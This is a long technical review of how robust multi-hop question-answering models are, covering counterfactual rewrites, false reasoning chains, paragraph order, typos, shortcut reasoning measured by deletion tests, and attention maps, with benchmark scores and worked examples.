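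Answering "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" takes two hops, from Dismore to Greenfield and from Greenfield to Hancock County, Indiana. Yun and colleagues have a language model turn the two hops into linked facts, replace the answer to each hop with an invented name, and rewrite the gold paragraphs to match. Dismore would then come from a fictional town in a fictional county. This changes the correct answer, unlike AddDoc and the attack by Bhuiya and colleagues. The question stays the same, including Dismore's real name.

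The language model then writes one false chain for each hop of the question. For Dismore, a chain that diverges at the first hop might describe the town where he went to school and name its county. A chain that diverges at the second hop might start from his correct (fictional) birthplace but name a county that the town borders. Each false answer is the same type as the right one, so a model can't succeed just by looking for the only county in the text.

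Yun and colleagues tested the two changes in turn on a strong model from 2025 and a small open one. These are their EM scores:

| Text supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Gold paragraphs with fictional names | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Fictional names and false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |
| Question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11.3 points, 8.2 from the fictional names and only 3.1 from the false chains. The split is similar for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models scored zero in the last row, which confirms that neither could answer from memory once the names had changed.

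The final figure for Gemini is uncertain. In the paper's main results, its score on the full dataset is 44.27 instead of 47.74, while Qwen's score is the same in both places. In a third set of results, Gemini scores 44.89 on two-hop questions, 45.13 on three-hop questions and 40.74 on four-hop questions. No average of these scores can reach 47.74, so 44.27 is probably correct. In that case, the false chains lower Gemini's score by 6.6 points, about twice as much as the first comparison implies, and the fictional names account for a little over half of the loss.

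Yun and colleagues attribute the effect of the fictional names to models' difficulty in overriding memorized facts. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. A model may have been filling in hard-to-read hops from memory, which it can't do with fictional names, so it could do worse even without being drawn to the real-world answer. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, since a language model produced the new paragraphs and answers, and Yun and colleagues report no check by human readers. Counting how often models gave the real-world answer would help to separate these explanations.

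Tao and colleagues' results offer a partial comparison, because they replaced the names in both the question and the text with invented ones, leaving the model no remembered facts for the text to contradict. On 73 MuSiQue questions, the new names lowered the average accuracy of three current models only from 94.9% to 93.0%. Adding complete competing chains then lowered it to 82.8%. Six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell from 65.5% to 58.8% with the new names and to 19.5% with the chains. The chains caused most of the drop in both groups. The models and the writing differ from those in CRiT-QA, but the contrast fits the idea that fictional facts cause more trouble when they concern a person the model has already learned facts about.

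Tao and colleagues also provide the best evidence that competing chains still mislead recent models rather than just confuse them. A typical planted chain changes a single relation. If the question is about a manuscript by someone's son, for example, the planted chain goes through a manuscript by that person's nephew. On the full set of 790 questions, between 64% and 70% of the current models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a planted chain. Ding and colleagues' attack provides weaker evidence, since only about half of the wrong answers were the fake one.

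CRiT-QA questions with more hops are harder, but the dataset can't show whether longer reasoning is the cause. GPT-4o's F1 falls from 52.78 on two-hop questions to 36.53 on four-hop ones. Four-hop questions also come with four false chains instead of two, so the model has to reject more false text as well as combine more facts.

### The same paragraphs in a different order

Reordering the ten paragraphs supplied with a HotpotQA question can change a model's score, even though it adds nothing false and doesn't affect the correct answer.

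The first well-known results on document position concern one-hop questions. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. With ten documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 76.8% of the time when that document came first, 61.2% when it came fifth and 62.4% when it came last. Claude 1.3 varied less, between 58.3% and 62.9%.

A multi-hop question has at least two gold paragraphs, so the distance between them might matter too. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, placed the gold paragraphs of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue at different positions among 20 documents. They tested only eight or nine arrangements per question, because two paragraphs can occupy 190 combinations of positions and four can occupy 4,845. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small open model MPT-7B generally did better when the gold paragraphs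 were next to each other than when distractors separated them. Asking for a chain of thought usually raised both models' scores, but the differences between positions remained.

Baker and colleagues concluded that distance itself does harm, but separating two paragraphs also moves at least one of them to a different part of the text. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) varied distance and position separately in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. They divided 18 documents into beginning, middle and end blocks of six, and tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions.

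When both gold paragraphs stayed in one block, moving them up to five places apart made little difference. Scores varied by an average of 1.9 points within a block, compared with 8.3 points between blocks. The researchers then put one gold paragraph in each of two blocks. Ministral-8B scored 29.7 EM with both paragraphs in the beginning block, 18.7 with both in the middle, and 21.5 with one in each. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect", because the worse-placed paragraph seems to limit the score.

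The name slightly overstates the result, since 21.5 is still above 18.7. A simple calculation shows what there is to explain. Suppose a model finds each paragraph independently, with probability b in the beginning block and m in the middle one, and then combines them successfully with probability c. Its expected scores would be

both in the beginning: c × b²

both in the middle: c × m²

one in each: c × b × m = √(cb² × cm²).

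For Ministral-8B, the last figure is √(29.7 × 18.7), or about 23.6. The actual score is two points lower, so a badly placed paragraph lowers the score somewhat more than it would if the model found each paragraph independently. But most of the drop from 29.7 is what we would expect if the model only found paragraphs in the middle less often.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling the models which two documents contained the answer. Scores with the gold paragraphs in the last block rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points, so these models can often combine the facts when told which documents to use. The researchers point out that the hint also makes combining the facts easier, because it narrows the search from 18 documents to two. The 11.5 points are therefore an upper estimate of how much scores drop because a model fails to notice a paragraph. Hints that named the wrong documents could lower scores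 substantially. With the gold paragraphs at the beginning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 41.6 on a subset of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions without a hint, but averaged 28.0 across several misleading hints.

Qwen3-8B was more robust in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering, and its accuracy stayed fairly steady even when it was given misleading hints. Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that such models score as well on long, noisy text as on the gold paragraphs alone. In their more detailed results on MuSiQue, however, the thinking mode also lost accuracy when distractors were present, and naming the right documents still raised its score by 2.6 to 5.3 points.

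The order of the gold paragraphs matters too. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) found that models did best when the paragraphs followed the order of the reasoning chain, which for the island question means Honolulu first and Laysan second. The likely reason is the causal mask, a rule in most language models that lets each word draw only on the words before it. If the Laysan paragraph comes first, the network processes "northwest of Honolulu" before it has read that Honolulu is the capital of Hawaii. Changing the mask so that words could also draw on later ones improved the results. But the mask can't be the whole explanation, because Flan-T5, whose encoder already reads in both directions, also did best with the paragraphs in chain order.

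How much two pieces of evidence differ in content may matter more than how far apart they are in the text. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) used 372 multi-hop questions to test AI agents that search collections of documents. When both pieces of evidence were in one document, the difference in content between their pages predicted difficulty better than the number of pages separating them. Agents also answered 75.7% of questions correctly when the evidence came from two documents, compared with 61.2% when it came from one. The study did not move the evidence, so the questions may differ in other ways. Its results still agree with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a longer gap is not the main problem.

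Most of the controlled experiments on position use small or old models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Tests with very long texts provide some indirect evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gave models up to a million characters of text and counted an answer as correct only if the model also identified the evidence. Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of two-hop questions right at the full length, compared with 100% of one-hop questions, so the second hop lowered its accuracy only slightly.

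Long text is much harder for models when it also contains false chains. Tao and colleagues hid true and false chains in documents of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models, including several released in mid-2026. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% of the 216 questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, while the other 14 models scored below 55%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a later relative of the model that reached 93% in the other test, scored 41.2%. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the false chains may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a high score on long text containing two true facts is a poor predictor of how well a model answers when false chains are present.

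### Typing errors and rewording

The experiments so far all use questions that a model must answer by combining facts. The most thorough recent study of typing errors and rewording, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), altered eight well-known tests, including school and university exam questions, programming tasks and mathematical word problems. None of them tests multi-hop reading across documents.

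The researchers made four groups of changes to the prompts. They introduced typing errors, extra spaces and split or merged words; padded the beginning and end of the prompt with special characters; added material such as personas, emotional phrases or explanations; and had GPT-4o reword the questions. To check that the correct answers hadn't changed, they used a language model as a judge and had three experts label samples of the riskiest changes. The altered text kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

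On the six multiple-choice tests, these were the largest drops within each group, in percentage points:

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added material | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each number is the effect of the most damaging change in that group, averaged over the six tests, so it is close to the worst case. Ordinary typing errors do less damage. Character-level errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the exam benchmark MMLU by about 2%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues treat its scores as a lower bound on its ability. Both models now have successors.

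Typing errors hurt Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 almost equally, so size alone did not protect against them. Padding hurt the small model badly but the two commercial models very little. Rewording did little harm, except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewordings may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. If so, people's own rewordings could do more damage.

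An average drop can also hide changes in both directions, with some answers becoming wrong and others becoming right. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If p_i is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, then

total variance = variance of p_i across questions + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when a model's answers to the same question switch between right and wrong as the wording changes. Suppose one model gets every version of half the questions right and every version of the rest wrong, while another gets half the versions of every question right. Both score 50%, but all of the first model's variance is in the first term and all of the second model's is in the second. For some models, the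 second term made up as much as half of the total. Each prompt was run only once, so this term also includes chance differences between runs, and the true effect of wording may be smaller.

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested heavier typing errors, damaging up to half of the words in a question, but they too used general benchmarks, and their models were small and open. Multi-hop questions could be more sensitive to such errors because a chain often depends on one name. Misspelling "Honolulu" in the Laysan paragraph, for example, would damage the word that connects that paragraph to the capital of Hawaii. A general exam question rarely depends on matching a name across two documents, so neither study's results can predict how much that error would lower accuracy.

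## Can a model be right without following every hop?

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly while skipping a hop, either by taking a shortcut through the supplied text or by recalling facts from training. Both would help explain why small changes to the text mislead models. A model that never identifies who employed Sachin Warrier has no basis for rejecting a false paragraph about another company's headquarters, and a model that relies on memory may do worse when the facts in the text are fictional.

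### Readers that see one paragraph or one sentence

We can test whether questions need several paragraphs by building a reader that can use only one at a time. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the question with each of HotpotQA's ten paragraphs separately, so the content of one paragraph couldn't affect how the network read another. For each paragraph, the network outputs an answer and a score for how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score.

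This reader scored 67.08 F1 on the development questions. On the hidden test questions, DFGN, which links entities across paragraphs, scored 68.49, and the best system in the comparison scored 69.76.

One of the questions asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The intended route is to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can pick that paragraph without making the first hop. Min and colleagues also tried cutting each question down to five words or symbols, starting from the question word, which reduces this one to "What is the former name". On these shortened questions, the reader's F1 fell only to 52.13, so much of its success came from finding the right type of answer.

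The researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the ten supplied paragraphs into account:

| Why one hop is or isn't enough | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question needs more than one hop | 27 |
| The distractors offer no other answer of the right type | 35 |
| Part of the question is redundant | 26 |
| The question only ever had one hop | 8 |
| The marked answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

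A question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures, for example, adds that he became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had one founder, so a reader can ignore that detail. Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. The one-paragraph reader did little better than chance on those that clearly required both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

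Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, went further and scored each sentence separately. Their model picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of questions from WikiHop, an earlier multiple-choice dataset. Random picks would succeed about 5% and 7% of the time.

One HotpotQA question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence placing the Oberoi Group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without connecting the family to the company. But choosing a sentence is easier than choosing an answer, and some sentences contain several plausible answers, so these percentages overstate how many questions the model could fully answer.

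Many WikiHop questions could also be answered without the text. A model that saw only the question and the answer options chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while a much more elaborate model that read the text scored 61.3%. For example, if a question asks for someone's employer and only one option is an organization, a model can choose that option without reading the text.

A model can answer some two-hop questions without seeing the first hop's evidence, even if it wasn't trained on HotpotQA. In *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, Malon and Bai (2020) trained a model only on single-passage questions, then tested it on two-hop questions from HotpotQA. For each question, they gave it just the gold paragraph that contained the answer. It got 27.6% exactly right, though being given the right paragraph helped it a lot.

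Better distractors can block some shortcuts. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the Wikipedia paragraphs that their own question-answering model scored as most likely to contain the answer, and the model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After they retrained it on questions with similar distractors, its F1 rose to 60.10. The model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have learned other ways to pick out the answer.

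Ho and colleagues found that a one-hop BERT reader scored 8.7 F1 points lower on their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, than on HotpotQA, and concluded that many of their questions need several hops. But HotpotQA's first model, which can read across paragraphs, also gave worse answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of the 8.7 points may therefore reflect harder questions rather than fewer shortcuts.

These experiments all show that shortcuts exist, but not that other models use them. DFGN, for example, could connect the bonobo to its reserve even though the question doesn't require that connection.

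### The disconnected-reasoning test

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, who later built MuSiQue, designed a test of how far a particular model depends on shortcuts (*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, 2020). They define disconnected reasoning as using the supporting facts separately, so that none affects how another is chosen or used.

Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A connected reader finds the year, 1947, and uses it to look for the country. A disconnected reader picks the only sentence about the start of the Cold War and, separately, the only sentence about a country gaining independence. It answers "India" and names both supporting facts correctly without using the year to choose the country.

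Suppose the context C contains two needed facts, f₁ and f₂. Trivedi and colleagues treat each gold paragraph as one fact. A model that uses the facts separately should handle f₂ in the same way whether or not f₁ is present. Its answer should therefore be recoverable from two runs, neither of which includes both facts:

C without f₁ → answer a₁, with confidence s₁

C without f₂ → answer a₂, with confidence s₂

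The test keeps the answer with the higher confidence. For the island question, a model might answer "Laysan" with high confidence when the Honolulu paragraph is missing, and "Oahu" with low confidence when the Laysan paragraph is missing. The test would keep "Laysan", which is correct, so the model wouldn't need to see both paragraphs together.

To turn this into a score, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the model's ordinary score and its test score for each question. A lucky test answer therefore earns nothing if the model normally gets the question wrong. The remaining points are the ones they attribute to connected reasoning:

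connected points = average ordinary score − average of min(ordinary score, test score).

For questions with more than two facts, the test covers every way of dividing the facts into two groups. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n facts, so a three-hop question has three. If any division gives the right answer, the test counts the reasoning as disconnected.

XLNet had a standard F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. The test could reproduce 54.4 of those points without ever showing the model both gold paragraphs at once, and counted only the other 17.5 as connected reasoning. A rebuilt version of HotpotQA's first model had an F1 of 60.2 but roughly as many points from connected reasoning. Most of XLNet's improvement over the older model therefore didn't depend on seeing the two facts together.

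As a check, the researchers trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored almost the same on the test as on the ordinary questions, because it cannot connect paragraphs.

The 17.5 points are a rough estimate of connected reasoning and may be too high or too low. In the run without the answer paragraph, a model may give a wrong answer with more confidence than it gives the correct answer in the other run. The test then counts the correct answer as connected reasoning, even if the model normally takes a shortcut. The test can also miss connected reasoning. A model that learned in training that Honolulu is the capital of Hawaii can follow both hops without the Honolulu paragraph, but the test counts this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and note that a model may behave differently on partial text than on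 full text.

Language models can also often answer when a paragraph is missing. Bhuiya and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B scores an F1 of 44.2 on such text and 68.7 on the full text, although the two question sets differ in size.

### Asking about each hop separately

A model that follows both hops of a question should be able to answer each hop when asked it separately. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) tested this on 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA. A program split each question in two and identified the bridge entity, and people checked and corrected the results.

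A model was asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective, and it correctly answered 1999. But when asked the first sub-question, which film that was, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It correctly answered the second sub-question, about the year of the promo for *End of Days*. The words "Guns N' Roses" may have been enough to find the year.

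The table gives the percentage of questions with each pattern of results for three trained readers, using exact match:

| Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| right | right | wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| right | wrong | right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
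| wrong | right | right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly. Tang and colleagues define its failure rate as the share of these for which it missed at least one sub-question:

(9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5) / 58.1 = 60.4%.

The rates for DecompRC and CogQA are 50.4% and 49.8%.

Exact match inflates these figures by rejecting some correct answers, such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". Tang and colleagues also used a looser standard based on F1 and on whether one answer contains the other. Under that standard, DFGN's failure rate is 48.9%, and the other two models' rates are between 38% and 39%.

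Not all of the remaining failures suggest a skipped hop. The second sub-question names the bridge entity and has the same answer as the whole question, so skipping the first hop can't explain why a model misses it. These models had trained on long two-hop questions, and the simpler wording may have confused them. The pattern that best fits a shortcut is a wrong answer to the first sub-question and right answers to both the second and the whole question. By exact match, DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly. It showed this pattern on 17.9% of all questions, or 31% of those it got right. Even then, a model might use the link to *End of Days* while reading but fail to name the film when asked.

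Bhuiya and colleagues gave the same questions to Llama-2-13B and counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.5. The model answered 52.1% of the whole questions correctly, including 10.7% for which it missed a sub-question. It thus missed a sub-question for about 21% of its correct answers (10.7 / 52.1), well below the trained readers' rates even under their looser standard. The opposite failure was more common. On 25% of all the questions, Llama-2-13B got both sub-questions right but the whole question wrong.

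*Omanic*, a study from March 2026, found the same difficulty in newer models. It tested them on 967 four-hop questions without supporting documents, so the models had to rely on memory. One question starts from the play *Candida*, whose author, Bernard Shaw, was a citizen of Ireland. A separate step is to count the three-person committees that can be formed from seven candidates, which gives 35. The last step is to find the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael.

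Even when models answered all four steps correctly one at a time, they chose the right answer to the whole question only about 60% of the time without writing out their reasoning. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since there were only four options. Writing out the reasoning first helped models combine the facts they knew, which raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points. But it couldn't supply missing facts, so the gain shrank with each step a model couldn't answer and vanished at three.

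The fourth step was the hardest for every model. GPT-5.4, answering directly, got 85% to 87% on each of the first three steps but only 66.1% on the fourth. *Omanic* attributes this to the difficulty of combining facts late in a chain. A simpler explanation is that the fourth questions are themselves harder. The models received the correct earlier answers, but the Fine Gael step still requires some arithmetic and the founding dates of political parties.

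Errors from earlier steps added only a little to the error rate on later ones. With direct answering, the average error rate on the fourth step was 33.0% when models had to use their own earlier answers, 4.7 points higher than when they were given the correct answers.

### Removing the evidence for one hop at a time

*REALHOP*, from September 2026, is the most detailed recent test of whether models need every hop. Tao and colleagues first ask a model a question with the full text. If it answers correctly, they remove the evidence for one hop and ask again, then restore that evidence and repeat for the next hop. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) measures how often removing a hop's evidence makes the model fail.

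Let I⁺ be the set of questions that the model answers correctly with the full text, and let Hᵢ be the set of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

BNR = (1 / |I⁺|) × Σ over i in I⁺ of [(1 / |Hᵢ|) × Σ over h in Hᵢ of (1 − Dᵢₕ)].

The inner sum counts the deletions that make the model fail. Dividing by the number of hops keeps a four-hop question from counting more than a two-hop one.

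Suppose a model answers "Laysan" with the full text and also without the Honolulu paragraph, but fails without the Laysan paragraph. One of the two deletions changed the result, so the question scores 1/2. Suppose the model fails the question about Sachin Warrier's former employer after either deletion. That question scores 1. If the model gets a third question wrong even with the full text, that question doesn't count. The BNR is the average of the two scores, (1/2 + 1) / 2, or 75%.

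A model may also fail just because the text is shorter or has a gap in it. As a control, Tao and colleagues remove a similar amount of text that the question doesn't need. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on five sets of questions. The table gives the average percentages for the three models:

| Questions | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy after control deletion | Accuracy without one hop's evidence | BNR |
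|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| FalseCoTQA, MuSiQue questions with false chains | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| HotpotQA questions with Bhuiya and colleagues' false paragraphs | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

The control deletion barely changed accuracy on the three standard datasets, so losing the evidence itself must have caused most of the drop. But the drop was small. Without the evidence for a hop, the models still correctly answered most of the questions they had originally got right. 2WikiMultiHopQA did no better than HotpotQA on this measure, although Ho and colleagues' one-hop reader scored lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

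Shortcuts through the text can't fully explain the figure for HotpotQA. Each question there has two deletions, so a BNR of 16.6% means that the two failure rates add up to about 33%. Even if every failure came from removing the same piece of evidence, the models must still have answered correctly after that deletion about two-thirds of the time. For a bridge question, one of the deletions removes the marked evidence for the answer. A model that still answers correctly must be remembering the answer, guessing it or finding it somewhere else. Tao and colleagues removed only the marked sentences from HotpotQA's paragraphs, so the remaining sentences may sometimes have revealed the answer.

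### Does a surviving answer mean that the hop went unused?

If a model still answers correctly after some of the evidence is deleted, it has another route to the answer. But we can't infer from this which route it took when all the evidence was available.

People can also answer many of these questions with evidence missing. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored an F1 of 87.37. Another saw nine, without the gold paragraph that leads to the answer paragraph, and scored 82.06. The first group may well have used the extra paragraph, even though most of them could have answered without it.

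The same applies when a language model remembers from training that Honolulu is the capital of Hawaii and also reads this in the Honolulu paragraph. Removing the paragraph leaves the answer unchanged, whether or not the model had used it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that BNR measures whether an answer survives deletion, not whether the model used the hop internally. A low BNR is therefore good evidence that a set of questions doesn't require every hop, but weak evidence that models skip hops.

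A failure after deletion is more informative. If a model stops answering correctly when a paragraph is removed, but not when other text is removed, the paragraph probably made a difference to its answer. Some of these changes happen by chance, since most questions were asked only once in each condition. On MuSiQue, 2% to 3% of correct answers became wrong after the control deletion, so chance and general disruption probably account for only a small part of the 27.4%.

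A failure still doesn't show how the model used the paragraph. The model may have worked through the hops in order, or it may have compared several candidate answers and used the paragraph to rule some out. Both methods would produce the same BNR.

### Questions rebuilt to need every hop

Tao and colleagues then rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions to close the other routes. They made four main changes:

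1. They replaced the names with invented ones, so that a model can't remember the answer.
2. They split some facts in two. Instead of saying that a manuscript called *Winter Letters* is on display at Harbor Museum, the new text lists the manuscript under entry E7 of a catalogue and separately gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.
3. They added competing chains for each hop, such as the one through a nephew's manuscript instead of a son's.
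4. They inserted the new sentences into the existing passages and kept the original text as background.

Language models wrote the items, and automatic and model-based checks rejected faulty ones. Two people then reviewed a sample of 100, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. In the other two, a pronoun in the true chain referred to the wrong person.

Average BNR rose from 27.4% on the original questions to 94.4% on the rebuilt ones. With the full text, the three models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, so the result doesn't depend on only a few questions. The increase also held when Tao and colleagues counted only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. On the rebuilt questions, about 90% of correct answers stayed correct after a control deletion, compared with about 6% after needed evidence was removed.

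The models were the same in both tests, so the rise came from the changed questions, not from better reasoning. A correct answer to a rebuilt question is therefore much better evidence that the model used the supporting text.

Tao and colleagues added the changes in stages to a smaller sample of 80 questions to see which ones mattered. They dropped seven questions with faulty wording or answers. One of these asked for a child of Mahmoud Mirza's father, and every model reasonably answered "Mahmoud Mirza". "Strict" competing chains match the true chain up to the hop they target, where they differ in one relation. "Flexible" ones may differ at a later hop instead. The table gives average percentages for six earlier models and the three recent ones.

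| Version of the 73 questions | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, recent models | BNR, recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| New names and rewritten evidence | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible competing chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict competing chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both kinds | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The new names and rewritten evidence barely affected the recent models' accuracy but more than doubled the BNR, which means the models depended much more on the text. This is probably because they could no longer answer from memory, although splitting the facts may also have contributed.

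We can estimate how much of the remaining gap came from shortcuts in the text. The sample has 39 two-hop, 23 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions. The invented answer should appear only in the evidence for the last hop, so removing that evidence should almost always make a model fail. If it always did, and no other deletion had any effect, the BNR would be

(39 × 1/2 + 23 × 1/3 + 11 × 1/4) / 73 = 41%.

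Without competing chains, the actual BNR was 57.9%. Deletions of earlier hops therefore contributed only about 17 of a possible 59 points, so the models still found the answer after roughly 70% of these deletions. We would expect this if the question asks for a museum and the text mentions only one. With both kinds of competing chain, the models found the answer after only about 15% of these deletions. Memory and shortcuts in the text therefore both seem to have kept the original BNR low.

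Competing chains also make a high BNR harder to interpret. If someone deletes the sentence about the son's manuscript, the nephew's chain may be the only complete one left, and a model that has to answer will probably follow it. Its wrong answer shows that the deleted sentence mattered to the choice between the two museums, but not that the model had originally found the son first, then the manuscript and then the museum.

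Accuracy fell far more for the earlier models than for the recent ones. The earlier models may have relied more on shortcuts, or they may have followed the hops on the original text but been worse at telling a true chain from a false one. Tao and colleagues could not estimate BNR for the earlier models because those models gave too few correct answers to the rebuilt questions.

The rebuilding also worked on questions from FRAMES, a set that links each question to several Wikipedia articles. The three models answered about 98% of 81 original questions correctly, but BNR was only 7% to 8% before the rebuilding and 89% to 90% after it. FRAMES doesn't mark the hops, so a language model had to infer them, and the original BNR may have been low partly because that model missed some of the evidence.

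### Long documents

Long documents offer more places to find an answer. Tao and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They ran three trials, each with a different random continuous fifth of the text removed. If each question depended on one indispensable place in the text, 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the correct answers would stay correct in all three trials. Between 75% and 82% did. Many of these questions therefore have more than one route to the answer, although a model can also stay correct by guessing among the options.

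On their harder test, which has 216 new questions with true and competing chains scattered through long documents, BNR was between 96.5% and 98.1% for the three models they checked. These figures are based on fewer questions than the MuSiQue result, because the models answered only 27% to 41% of the new questions correctly with the full text.

Sixteen models took the full test three times each. Kimi K3 came third with an average of 54.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came fourth with 52.6%, behind Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other twelve scored between 42.4% and 26.1%, from highest to lowest: Grok 4.6, Hy4 Preview, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5 (tied), Qwen 3.7 Max and Kimi K2.6.

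The same models had all scored between 58.3% and 72.2% on the corresponding LongBench v2 questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first on those questions but twelfth on the new ones, with 29.5%. When Tao and colleagues offered four options for each new question, using the ends of competing chains as the wrong options, Gemini still scored only 38.9%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 94.4%. The change from multiple choice to open answers therefore doesn't explain Gemini's fall.

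## Do attention maps show which hops a model took?

Deleting a paragraph can show that a model needed it, but not how the model used it. Attention maps seem to show this more directly. A map shades each word by its attention weight, and some models compute new weights at every reasoning step. If the darkest words belong to the first hop at step one and to the second hop at step two, the model may have followed the hops in that order, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it.

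### Reading a map as a sequence of hops

Jiang and Bansal (2019) drew this conclusion in *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* about a reader they built from small modules. One HotpotQA question concerns the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, and asks what post she held in government. The first hop finds Shirley Temple, and the second finds her position. At each step, a controller assigns attention weights to the words of the question, uses them to average the words' vectors, and passes the result to the modules as a sub-question. The Find module searches the text for the first answer, and the Relocate module uses that answer to search for the next one.

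Jiang and Bansal show the controller's attention maps for four questions, "randomly chosen from the first 10 dev examples". For the Corliss Archer question, the attention falls mainly on the words about the actress at the first step and on the words about her government position at the second. Jiang and Bansal take these maps as a sign that the controller finds the sub-questions accurately and in the right order.

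Four questions are a small sample of the 3,702 development questions. A more basic problem is that the map shows only one of the ways the question reaches a module. The Find module also receives a separate vector for every word of the question, whatever weight the controller gave that word. The network could therefore use "government position" at the first step even if the map leaves those words blank.

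The training also encouraged maps of this kind. Jiang and Bansal trained the first Find module to pick out the bridge entity, because nothing else would have taught the controller which part of the question to handle first. Without that training, the network's EM score on the development questions fell from 50.67 to 46.56.

The network's behaviour under AddDoc is better evidence than the attention maps. False paragraphs lowered its EM score by 5.4 points, from 50.1 to 44.7, while a one-hop reader lost 9.1 points. But some readers that cannot connect paragraphs also lose little under AddDoc, and the result doesn't show whether the modules' intermediate outputs are faithful.

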